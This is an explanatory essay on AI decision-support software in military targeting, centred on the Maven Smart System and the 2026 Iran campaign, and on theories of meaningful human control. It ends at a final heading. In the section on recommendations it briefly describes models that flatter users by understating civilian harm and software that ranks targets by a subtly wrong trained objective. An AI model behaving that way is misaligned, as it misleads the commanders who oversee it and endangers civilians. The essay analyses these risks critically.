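# Human control over AI recommendations for irreversible military action, and how tiered authorization works and fails

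## From sensor data to strike: the steps, the people and the software

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, pick a weapon, obtain permission and carry out the attack. For most of its history, staff passed photographs, reports and slides from office to office until a commander had a proposed attack to approve. Software now does much of this work. It finds possible targets in sensor data, ranks them and proposes ways to strike them, while a person keeps the formal power to approve or reject a strike.

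The heaviest American use of AI targeting software so far came in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System. That was ten times as many as had been possible before the platform existed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The White House put the number of targets struck after 38 days at more than 13,000, as cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

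### Five functions

Armies often call the sequence from sensor data to strike the "kill chain". They divide the work in different ways, but somebody has to do five tasks.

| Function | The work | Who has traditionally done it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Turning images, intercepts and reports into claims about the world ("this building stores missiles") | Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists |
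| Recommendation | Proposing that a particular object be struck, and how soon | Intelligence staff and planners |
| Targeting | Checking the proposal, matching it with a weapon, estimating the harm | Targeteers (specialists in preparing targets) and lawyers |
| Authorization | Permitting the attack | A commander who holds the authority |
| Execution | Releasing the weapon | Aircrews and launch crews |

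US doctrine and current and former officials describe much the same roles in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) gives the order of the work, following an account by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets with the munitions in stock, and a lawyer tells the commander what the various strikes would entail. The plans directorate turns the database into a war plan, and the operations staff use that plan to write orders for the units.

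Unlike the other steps, recommendation never had its own office. Intelligence staff did part of it when they added a building to the database, and planners did the rest when they put the building in the plan. Software may have been adopted so easily for this step partly because no officer had to give up a power.

"Targeting" also has two meanings. Most of the literature uses it for the entire process. As one of the five functions, it means only turning a proposal into something a commander could responsibly approve. This includes target vetting, which checks that the intelligence is accurate, and target validation, which checks that a strike would be lawful, permitted by the rules in force and useful to the mission.

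The functions do not always run in order, either. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense American, NATO and Australian doctrine into a cycle of four phases: set the objectives, find targets and the means to hit them, carry out the mission, and assess the result. They point out that force is used in the third phase, but the decision to use it can originate in any of the first three.

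### One target, from image to weapon release

In a hypothetical case, a satellite photographs a long shed on the coast with two trucks parked beside it. A fishing cooperative has rented the shed since last spring, and the trucks carry ice. But a military database still lists the shed as a store for anti-ship missiles, as it has for six years.

Twenty years ago, an imagery specialist would have compared the picture with earlier ones, if anyone looked at it at all. CSIS notes that drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone watching the footage. Today a computer-vision model, software trained on labelled pictures to recognize objects, processes the image first. It draws a yellow box around each truck and labels it a missile transporter. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label, so she still does part of the analysis, but she starts from the model's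 claim about the picture instead of the picture itself.

A few clicks put the detection on a target board, where each target is a card that moves through columns from planning to completion. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this at a conference in March 2026, and Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, an unofficial transcript and summary of his talk, lists the steps. Our shed's card joins several hundred others, and the software ranks them by importance. Another program may condense the old reports about the site into a paragraph, and by then software has done most of the recommending.

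The targeteer then vets the card. She looks up the shed and finds the six-year-old entry, which agrees with the label on the trucks. The software proposes an aircraft or ship and gives the time it would need to reach the target; in Stanley's demonstration, the top match was four minutes and 23 seconds away. A lawyer reviews the strike as one on a missile store by a coast road and finds no legal obstacle. The shed is not on the no-strike list because nobody has entered a fishing cooperative at that address. The Pentagon may also use AI to evaluate whether a strike is legal, according to reports mentioned in an explainer by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York.

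The commander sees the card with its label, rank, proposed weapon and estimate of harm, and approves the strike. A launch crew receives the coordinates and fires. Drone video shows a collapsed roof, the card moves to the last column, and the software produces a new list.

### Decision support systems, autonomous weapons and the "loop"

None of this involved an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Such a system need not contain any AI, and Blanchard and Bruun note that landmines are sometimes counted as autonomous weapons. A decision support system is software that analyses data and offers assessments, rankings or options to a person who formally decides. Its output may be a description ("there are two trucks by the shed"), a prediction ("they will leave tonight") or a recommendation ("strike before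 dawn").

An autonomous weapon operates only in the phase when the mission is carried out, whereas decision support can be used in every phase. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies an ice truck may hit it at once, but the same error by a decision support system does no harm until a person acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun call the first risk direct and the second indirect, and they warn that the line between the two kinds of system can blur depending on how a force deploys them. The indirect path is safer, provided that the person catches some of the errors.

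Decision support systems date back to the 1970s, and the early ones followed rules that people had written by hand (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*). Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same input always gives the same answer, and an officer who doubts it can redo the calculation on paper. Systems that learn patterns from large amounts of data are harder to check, because the route from input to output is often difficult to follow. An officer who doubts such a system's identification of a truck as a missile transporter has to look for other evidence.

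Wood and colleagues also separate systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets, because a criticism of one may not apply to the other. The yellow box is an example of the first, and the ranked list is an example of the second. The distinction is useful but easy to lose when a platform does both on one screen. The word "support" is also a little generous, because it suggests that these systems strengthen the human role. Nadibaidze and colleagues keep the word because it is the common term, but they do not assume that the systems have this effect.

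Soldiers and diplomats often sort these arrangements by where the human stands relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human *in* the loop, a weapon fires only after a person acts to allow it. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon acts by itself while a supervisor watches and can override it. With the human *out of* the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active, as with a buried landmine.

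On this scheme a decision support system always has a human in the loop, by definition. This is only limited reassurance, because the labels depend only on whose action is needed before force is used, not on how much that person knew. A commander who clicks after four seconds is as much in the loop as one who studies the shed for an hour. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, David Deptula, the retired general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, similarly distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. He adds that the standard that matters is whether commanders and operators keep "appropriate human judgment over the use of force". That standard is better than his distinction, because the same software could support or control the kill chain depending on who is using it and how rushed they are.

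### What the Maven Smart System does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have computers pick out objects in drone video. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over as the main contractor. The Maven Smart System grew out of the project. It is the software platform in which people work, and the object-recognition models are one of its many feeds.

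US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, a figure CSIS takes from journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. The sources include satellite images, drone video, radar signals, intercepted communications and written intelligence. Officials say the text alone comes to about six million pages a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). All of the data appears on a single map, where users can switch layers on and off, see the boxes the vision models have drawn, and confirm or reject the labels. Stanley says staff previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems.

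The platform ranks both targets and the means of attacking them. Commanders can call up lists of targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, and have them ordered by strategic importance, according to Klare. Once a user has picked a target, the software lists the available aircraft, ships or batteries and orders them by time to strike, distance and fuel. It also proposes munitions, taking into account stockpile levels and past performance, according to The Decoder, which cites the *Guardian*.

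The first ranking uses quantities that an officer can check and dispute, such as whether a ship is twelve minutes away. The second uses "importance", which has no unit of measurement, and the public accounts do not explain how the software determines it. The second ranking also has more influence on who gets attacked.

Reports seem to conflict on the role of the large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. The platform has included Anthropic's model Claude since late 2024. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report in which two people familiar with the programme said that Maven with Claude had generated hundreds of possible targets for Iran, supplied exact coordinates and ranked them. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that does not itself recommend targets and serves as an interface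 that helps the other components work together. Part of its argument is that Maven was already fusing data and assessing damage before any language model was added.

The two accounts can be reconciled, because the *Post*'s sources described what the combined system produced, while Defense One was asking which component did what. Neither had the design documents. The Pentagon's description falls between the two. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, a spokesperson said the system can sift libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. A former technology chief for Maven, quoted by CSIS, said language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time.

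Even if the modest version is right and the language model never nominates anything, it still matters a good deal. If the commander reads the model's paragraph instead of forty reports, the model's output determines which facts she weighs. In the case of the shed, one of those reports might have mentioned the ice, and the paragraph might have left it out.

The model that does this work is likely to change. Shortly before the Iran campaign, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, after the company refused contract terms that would allow "any lawful use" of Claude. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Use of the platform itself is spreading. Terrill reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October 2026. *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making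 with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that Poland signed a contract for it the following month.

### A person approves every strike

Pentagon policy still requires that humans select all targets, and officials say that they do. There is a decent argument that software improves the selection. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that his people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software gathered the data, they could in principle spend all their time on analysis.

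CSIS holds that the platform speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its most striking evidence is about output. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The smaller cell also meant that far fewer people could notice something wrong with a target. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that, before the attack on Iran, much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes, when it had once taken hours. Commanders seem to have used the saved time for more targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that the windows in which operators review the material are now "exceedingly small".

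The shed is a hypothetical but plausible example. Officials blame outdated intelligence for the American strike that destroyed a school in Minab on the first day of the war. Everyone who handled the shed's card did a recognizable job: the analyst confirmed a label, the targeteer found a matching entry, the lawyer assessed an attack on a missile store, and the commander gave an order she had the authority to give. She could have refused, but she had not picked the shed from the several hundred cards or chosen the facts on its card, and nothing in front of her gave her a reason to refuse. The record will correctly show that a human authorized the strike, but it is much harder to say what she decided.

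## What meaningful human control is

The commander in the shed case lacked what is usually called meaningful human control, which requires a person's part in a use of force to be substantive and not merely formal. Campaigners, armed forces and philosophers all use the phrase, but they mean different things by it.

### A complaint about British policy

In March 2013 a British defence minister promised the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would "always be under human control". His ministry's 2011 doctrine had described it as "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its sensors without asking anyone. The doctrine held that this could be entirely legal if the controlling system had properly assessed the rules of war. *Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, contrasts the two statements and objects that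 a promise of "human control" rules out nothing. A person always sets some of the parameters of a weapon's mission, if only the area it is to search, so a government could keep the promise while its machines chose whom to kill.

The group added the word "meaningful" to close that gap, and listed what it thought the word required. Operators and planners need to know the context of the target area, why any particular object is suggested as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. These requirements apply to each individual attack, so general control over the weapon is not enough.

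The demand for information fits the Maven Smart System better than most killer robots, because only a person who receives recommendations needs to know the reasons for them. Article 36 (2015) wrote that control had to be more than a person pressing a button in response to a computer's instructions. The group has also called for "legal decision-making and deliberative moral reasoning" by human beings for each attack. Many attacks carried out without any computer would have failed to meet this high standard.

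The phrase "meaningful human control" spread faster than an agreed definition of it. Moyes (2016) brought it to a UN meeting of experts in Geneva in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, drawing on work with the researcher Heather Roff. But *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observed that many people had dropped the words "over individual attacks". Some meant control over weapon systems, others control over the functions of selecting and engaging targets. The difference is large. The commander in the shed case had excellent control over the missile, which went where she sent it, but very little control over the attack.

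In 2015 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence analysts, traced the idea back to the invention of the bow and arrow, writing that armed forces have tried ever since to make sure that weapons do what their users intend. They also gave the standard example of human control that is not meaningful, in which a person is in the loop and nothing happens without her, but she pushes a button "in a reflex" whenever a light goes on.

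### Tracking and tracing

By 2018 there was still no detailed theory of what separates real control from nominal control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, built one from the philosophy of free will. They started with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action only if it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and would respond to strong reasons against the action. An agoraphobic who cannot step outside to help a stranger fails the test of responsiveness. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but fails the test of ownership because somebody else implanted that way of deciding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied both tests to the whole system of machines, interfaces and the people who use them.

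Their *tracking* condition concerns responsiveness. A decision-making system is under meaningful human control only if it demonstrably and verifiably responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware lie between a person and the final effect. "Moral reasons" here include plain facts that bear on what to do, such as whether there are children at the target. The philosophers spelled out the idea with two conditionals from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge:

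- If there were children at the target, the system would represent them as present.
- If there were no children there, the system would not represent them as present.

The system's behaviour must then change to match, so if the facts give the people in charge a reason to call off the attack, the attack must not go ahead. A system can produce correct outputs for years without tracking anything relevant. In an example the philosophers borrow from computer science, a program learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies well by checking for snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

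*Tracing* requires the system's actions to be traceable to a proper moral understanding on the part of at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects its use may have, and that others may legitimately blame them for those effects given their role.

The same person must both understand the machine's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a machine's limits well but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overrate the machine. Each group meets only half of the condition. The shed could easily be such a case, if an engineer knew how often the vision model mistakes a delivery truck for a missile transporter and the commander knew only that the order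 was hers. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) says the concept's purpose is to avoid such gaps, in which no moral agent is responsible.

Neither condition requires a human in the loop. The system may track the reasons of a designer or a legislator instead of the operator's, and the person its actions trace back to may be far from the scene. Control also doesn't make an attack right. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack is responsible for the crime precisely because she satisfies both conditions. The paper acknowledges that its account gives less practical help in deciding whose reasons are relevant and how responsive to them a system must be.

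### Judgment and command as rival words

American policy uses different wording. The Pentagon wants autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", according to its directive, quoted by Wood (2026) in *Ethics and Information Technology*. The directive also requires designs that trained operators can readily understand, with transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

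Judgment takes place in a person's head, so a person can exercise it without controlling the event being judged. A lawyer who realizes that the shed holds fish, but cannot stop the strike, has judgment without control. A commander who approves the card unread has control in a thin sense, since the strike cannot proceed without her approval, but she has used no judgment. Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR, quoted by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, preferred "control" because she found "judgment" more passive. The American word, "judgment", has an advantage for decision support, since the approver is there mostly to judge. The weaker part of the American formula is "appropriate", which sets no minimum, so an officer in a hurry can always decide that a low level was appropriate.

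UN negotiators have since combined the two words in their 2025 draft text, which refers to "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood suspects that some states had come to see the older phrase as too political, but he sees no change in the underlying idea. After more than a dozen years of talks, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) rates the odds of common measures any time soon as "slim to none". It blames this in large part on the states' insistence on using meaningful human control to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. That criticism is fair when applied to diplomacy, because a phrase that everybody can endorse will not settle which weapons to ban. The phrase could still help a headquarters judge whether its own approvals are real, if somebody turned it into conditions that an inspector could check.

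A more radical suggestion is to give up control and speak of command. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, define meaningful human control as direct oversight of a system's actions with the ability to intervene. They think this wastes the machine's autonomy. It also relies on a communications link that an enemy will try to cut. Their model is "mission command", the practice in which a superior states the purpose and limits of an operation and leaves subordinates to work out the method. (The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who meant something else by it: bounded instructions given in advance, like the directives that patients leave for their doctors.)

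Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a fictional driverless vehicle that evacuates a wounded soldier. The vehicle offers the commander three routes. He compares them, picks one with partial cover, and tells the vehicle to consult him before any deviation that adds more than 5 percent to the travel time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 percent, but the radio fails and the vehicle takes the detour without consulting him. The commander approves it later, when the vehicle's message gets through.

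For an ambulance this is probably the right behaviour. But if the vehicle had been attacking targets, the commander would have been approving an attack already under way. The story also shows that changing the word makes little difference to decision support. The commander could give a sensible order because he had three routes to choose from, risk figures for each and time to adjust the trade-offs. The advocates of control were asking for much the same things.

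### Extending the requirement to software that only advises

In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue that a demand for human control is not redundant even when a person makes the final decision by design. The chapter builds on the model for weapons that Amoroso and Tamburrini developed in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. It starts from the three roles of a person in a weapon system, which are to catch failures the machine misses, to be someone who can be held accountable, and to act as a moral agent where force is used. With decision support, the first role suffers most. An approver with no means of checking a recommendation cannot catch a bad one, so her presence amounts to a façade of control.

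For autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants people to be able to assess whether a weapon is confined to legitimate military targets, and to intervene if it is not. Amoroso and colleagues wrote a parallel requirement for decision support. The people who decide must be in a position to do four things:

1. assess whether the software's perceptual inferences are true (is that a missile transporter?);
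2. form considered and well-informed judgments about its recommendations (is the shed worth striking?);
3. evaluate the likely real-world effects of acting on them (who is inside?);
4. filter its information and advice (may this card go in the bin?).

The first item is more workable if commanders may rely on other people's checks, since a literal reading would require every general to re-examine satellite photographs. This reading draws on a case that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, in which a pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics whose work he cannot repeat. He must still check that the cockpit will allow him to do what he ought to do, or have others check it for him. If he skips this and the system later prevents him from avoiding a collision, the responsibility traces back to the check he did not make. Designers have a matching duty not to make such checks unduly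 difficult. By analogy, a commander may rely on an analyst's confirmation of a label, provided that the analyst tested it and the commander can find out how.

Most of the pressure on these four abilities comes from lack of time, and Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two causes of that shortage. In nuclear early warning the shortage is inherent, since a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Software may detect a launch sooner, but verifying the detection could use up all the time gained. In Gaza, according to Israeli sources who spoke to *+972 Magazine*, the shortage was induced, because superiors expected human reviewers to keep pace with a machine that produced targets quickly. The distinction is useful because the two shortages need different remedies. A headquarters can relieve an induced shortage by lowering a quota, but it can't change how long a missile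 takes to arrive.

### The charge of a ban in disguise

Wood accepts that people should meaningfully control every weapon they use, but denies that they must do so at the moment of attack or for each attack separately. Anti-missile systems often fire without a human decision about each shot, because no human could decide quickly enough, and few people object to them. Some munitions scatter several warheads over an area. If every impact counts as an individual attack, the crew that launched them controlled none of the attacks. He therefore calls the demand for direct control over individual attacks "untenable", and says that some versions of the principle are bans in disguise. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) is a good example. It defines fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without meaningful human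 control, so anyone who accepts the principle has already accepted the case against the weapons.

Wood would place control at the stage where people set the rules that a weapon follows. Sean Welsh, another writer on autonomous weapons, calls this the policy loop, and calls the stage where the weapon carries out the rules the firing loop. Suppose an anti-tank weapon can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. An operator who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, send it out at night, limit its range and have it switch itself off after an hour. Nobody supervises the weapon in flight, but its effects still follow closely from what the operator wanted.

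Wood has a separate argument against the tracking condition. In his example, he sets his office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, but a colleague is coming whose illness makes a cold room dangerous. The thermostat cannot detect this and lets the room get too cold. Wood says that he still controlled the thermostat and was forgetful. Similarly, a man who fires blindly into the air controls his gun and uses it with gross negligence. Wood adds that if a gust of wind were enough to destroy control, people could have control only in good weather.

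The best reply to the thermostat objection is that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the tracking condition to the device together with its users and the arrangements around it, not to the device alone. They also allowed designers to meet it by simplifying the environment, for instance by giving driverless cars their own lanes. A person with a thermostat can respond to the colleague's illness, and forgetting once does not remove that capacity. Wood's operator who keeps the anti-tank weapon away from farms likewise simplifies the environment, so the combined system responds to the difference between tanks and bulldozers even though the weapon cannot. The man firing into the air controls the gun but not who gets hit, so he lacks the control over attacks that Article 36 asked for. How much wind reduces that control is a matter of degree, and a marksman can allow for it.

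The charge of a disguised ban applies better to some campaigners than to the founding text. Article 36 recognized in 2013 that one attack may include several target objects. It also discussed ship-mounted anti-missile guns, and reported the argument that operators can use them lawfully if they understand the sensor and limit where and for how long the gun works. This is very close to Wood's position. The group objected that British doctrine gave no guidance on where to set the limits. It thought control would fail once a system carried out several attacks that each needed fresh consideration of the target and its surroundings. Wood has shown that control need not be exercised at the last second, but has not shown that one decision can cover any number of attacks.

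Wood distinguishes systems that extend a user's will from systems onto which users offload it, and he concludes that an autonomous weapon can be the first kind. Its operator has to think through the target, the bystanders and the limits in advance, because there will be no later chance. The user of a decision support system gets the machine's answer first and starts thinking afterwards, if at all. Wood does not condemn all such software, and he expects design and training to make a great difference. Still, he defends fully autonomous weapons and thinks human agency may be more likely to disappear when a human approves every strike. His objection to strict readings of meaningful human control is therefore also an argument for extending the principle to decision support.

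### Five working conditions

The tracking condition can be used to test a single approval. The shed is in fact a fishing cooperative. For the commander to stop the strike, some sign of the fish must reach her, she must have time to notice it and think about it, she must have a reasonable alternative, and the strike must stop when she says no. If any of these is missing, the strike goes ahead whatever is in the shed, and her approval fails the test. The tracing condition also requires that she understand what she is relying on and know that the result will count as hers.

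| Condition | What it requires | The commander and the shed |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate information | What the approver sees would be noticeably different if the target were unlawful or the harm excessive | Missing: the card would have looked the same |
| Enough time | She can absorb the information, and ask for more, before the decision falls due | Doubtful, with several hundred cards waiting |
| Real alternatives | At least one acceptable course besides the proposed strike is open to her, and she knows of it | Probably met: she could have asked for another look |
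| Power to refuse | Her refusal stops the strike, at a price she can reasonably bear | Met on paper |
| Answerability | She understands the system's capabilities and limits, and others can hold her to account for the outcome | Half met: she had the authority but did not know how the label arose |

Earlier definitions support much of this. Hepworth and colleagues draw on two earlier reviews to list the elements that most accounts of control share: trained operators with clear information, a means of intervening and enough time to use it, predictable and well-tested systems, and a framework of accountability. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, likewise describe control as the capacity to make informed choices within an adequate time. The table has no row for reliable systems because reliability is a property of the machine. The table covers it under information, because an approver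 who does not know how often the labels are wrong cannot tell how much to trust them.

The definitions pay less attention to whether the commander has alternatives, and often treat having them as the same as being able to refuse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell an old philosophical example that shows the difference. A captain tells Jim, a visitor, to choose one prisoner to be shot, and if Jim refuses, all of them will be shot. Jim is free to refuse, but the captain has made refusing the worse option. On the reading they follow, responsibility traces back to the captain, who designed the choice. A target board that offers only strikes, ranked from best to worst, is a milder version of the same design, because a commander who rejects one strike is only offered another.

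An officer must also be able to refuse a recommendation in practice, which takes more than a "reject" button. Liu and Xu give the example of a doctor who disputes a diagnostic program's conclusion. The system must let the doctor change the result, and the changed result must take effect. Amoroso and colleagues add that an officer who wrongly overrides the software will be blamed personally, whereas one who wrongly follows it can blame the software. With these incentives, many officers will never use their power to refuse.

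The five conditions make human control possible but do not guarantee it, because people with plenty of time and information still defer to machines. An organization also cannot meet the conditions by dividing them among different people. If the analyst has the information and the commander has the power to refuse, the strike goes ahead unless the analyst's doubt reaches the commander in time.

### Four hard cases

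An officer who lays an anti-tank landmine may meet every condition for control that day. She knows the road, has studied the traffic, and could put the mine elsewhere or not lay it, and her name is on the map. The mine explodes under anything heavy enough to set it off. While only tanks use the road, this doesn't weaken her claim to control, and Wood would say that she has extended her will. Two years later, the front has moved and farmers have returned with tractors. The information behind her decision is out of date, and she has no way to withdraw the decision. It seems more accurate to say that she had control and later lost it than that she never had it or still has it. If control required human action at each explosion, she would never have had it, and if it were tested only when she laid the mine, she would still have it. Because control can be lost over time, a mine that disarms itself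 after a month is morally as well as technically different from one that stays armed.

With a **fire-and-forget missile**, which guides itself to the target, the crew also loses the power to refuse after launch. Most people are untroubled by this because the flight is short. Little can change at the target in forty seconds, so a good decision at launch is usually still a good decision at impact. A bus could still come round the corner, and crews have to allow for such risks when they choose the time and place. The missile and the mine both act without supervision, but they differ in how long the human decision stays valid compared with how long the weapon stays dangerous.

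An officer who signs off on a hundred targets in an hour has 36 seconds for each. Each signature meets Article 36's requirement of a positive action and makes her formally accountable, but whether she has control depends on the deliberation that came before it. If a staff spent three months confirming that the targets are radar stations, and she followed that work, her signatures may simply formalize a single well-considered decision. If the list came from a ranking program that morning, she has time to read each label but not to question it. One of *+972*'s sources, cited by Amoroso and colleagues, said that he spent about 20 seconds on each person the software had marked, mainly to make sure that the target was male. Defenders of such a process could argue that control lies with whoever set the program's criteria. The tracing condition allows this, but they must then name that person and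 show that he understood the program's limits and accepts responsibility for the deaths.

The last case is the **rubber stamp that happens to be right**. The commander approves the card without reading it, the shed does hold missiles, and no civilian is hurt. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example about knowledge that applies to her. You watch Roger Federer serve for the Wimbledon title and switch off the television, believing he has won. In fact, rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing last year's final. Federer does go on to win the real match. Your belief was true, and you had good grounds for it, but you did not know he had won, because you would have believed the same if he had lost. Likewise, the commander would have approved the same card if the shed had held no missiles.

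A serious objection is that good enough software would not have recommended a shed full of fish, so the system as a whole tracks the facts even though the commander does not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would have to accept this, since they do not require the reasons tracked to be the operator's. But then the people who built, tested and configured the software have the control, and the commander's signature only puts a misleading name on the record. The objection also assumes that the software is reliable in the case at hand, which nobody can establish. As Amoroso and colleagues point out, high measured accuracy does not let anyone predict what a system will do with a particular input. An approver is needed for the cases where the software is wrong, and a long run of correct strikes that she approved without reading the recommendations is no evidence of what she would do in such a case.

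## When a recommendation becomes the decision

A commander who reads every recommendation carefully still chooses only among the options her software shows her. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". People also tend to defer to a recommendation once they have seen it, but the software limits a commander's options even when she judges each recommendation independently.

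### How advice narrows a choice

The simplest way for a recommendation to become the decision is by omission. A summary that drops the one report of ice at the shed is accurate about almost everything and looks just as complete as one that includes it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list a related failure, sycophancy, in which a model's output fits what its users hope to read. For example, the model might understate the expected civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission.

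When a commander doesn't have time to review every target, the software's ranking determines which ones she considers. Suppose the target board lists 300 targets and she has time for the top 50. She approves or rejects those, but nobody decides anything about the other 250. Which targets she reviews therefore depends heavily on what the designers rewarded in training. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe software that ranks low-value targets that are easy to confirm above high-value ones that are hard to confirm, because its training rewarded a subtly wrong objective. Such software could rank a camouflaged missile battery 200th, and the battery would be left alone all day without anyone having chosen that.

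Confidence figures are easy to misread. A "90 percent" beside the box around a truck should mean that nine in ten boxes with that figure are right. Engineers call a model calibrated if this holds for its figures, and many models are not. Even if the model is calibrated, the 90 percent covers only the identification of the truck, while the case for the strike also depends on whether the shed still stores missiles. If the chance of that is 70 percent and the two claims are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which leaves a 37 percent chance that the strike rests on a mistake. One card could print "missile transporter, 90%" and another "case for a strike, 63%" on the same evidence, and commanders are unlikely to approve both equally often. A phrase such as "high confidence" is even less precise, because it could describe either number.

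The software may also generate the options. In the memo's example, an analyst learns that a target is about to move and asks for new strike options that use only the forces already in the area. The software returns a revised plan, notes that the available munition has a larger blast radius, and updates its estimate of civilian harm. The system is working well here, and the officers can weigh the extra harm against the risk that the target escapes. But the request has ruled out a smaller bomb an hour away, and the screen doesn't show the option of following the target and striking it where fewer civilians are nearby.

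### A cut-off moves by five points

A threshold is the score below which the software does not show an item. Suppose the database wrongly lists missiles at the fishing cooperative's shed, and a convoy will pass within their range in 24 hours. Planning software generates five ways to protect the convoy. Each option's score is the estimated percent chance that the convoy gets through unharmed, minus two points for every hour the option takes.

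| Option | Estimated chance | Hours | Score | Shown at 60? | Shown at 65? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire a ship's missile at the shed now | 90 | 0 | 90 | Yes | Yes |
| Bomb the shed from an aircraft after dark | 92 | 6 | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Hit the trucks when they leave | 78 | 4 | 70 | Yes | Yes |
| Watch the shed by drone, and strike only if missiles appear | 80 | 8 | 64 | Yes | No |
| Send the convoy by another route | 70 | 10 | 50 | No | No |

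For months the software showed every option that scored at least 60. Commanders complained that the lists were too long, so an administrator raised the cut-off to 65. No strike was pending, and nobody thought of the change as a decision about the use of force. On the day of the decision, the commander sees three options, all of them attacks.

The drone was the right choice. It would have used eight of the 24 hours and shown people carrying crates of fish. It scored badly because the formula penalizes time and gives no credit for discovering that the database is wrong. All five estimates are based on the assumption that the missiles are there.

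When the administrator moved the cut-off, the drone dropped off the commander's list, though no score changed. She can compare the three listed attacks thoroughly, and the log will record that she chose among alternatives, but if she rejects the missile, only the bomb and the trucks are left. A good commander might still think of the drone herself. But the protection then depends on her imagination, and a list of three gives her the impression that somebody has already considered the other options.

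Thresholds for detecting targets raise the same problem, except that moving them in either direction does some harm. Suppose there are 10,000 buildings along the coast and 100 of them store missiles. At a strict setting, the model flags 70 of the 100 and 1 percent of the other 9,900, or 99 buildings. At a looser setting, it flags 90 of the 100 and 5 percent of the rest, or 495 buildings. The looser setting misses 10 missile stores instead of 30, but the share of flagged buildings that hold missiles falls from 41 percent to 15 percent. Which setting is better depends on how many buildings without missiles, such as fishing sheds, an army is prepared to put at risk to find 20 more missile stores. A commander should decide that, even if the threshold looks like a technical setting.

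### The argument that final approval comes too late

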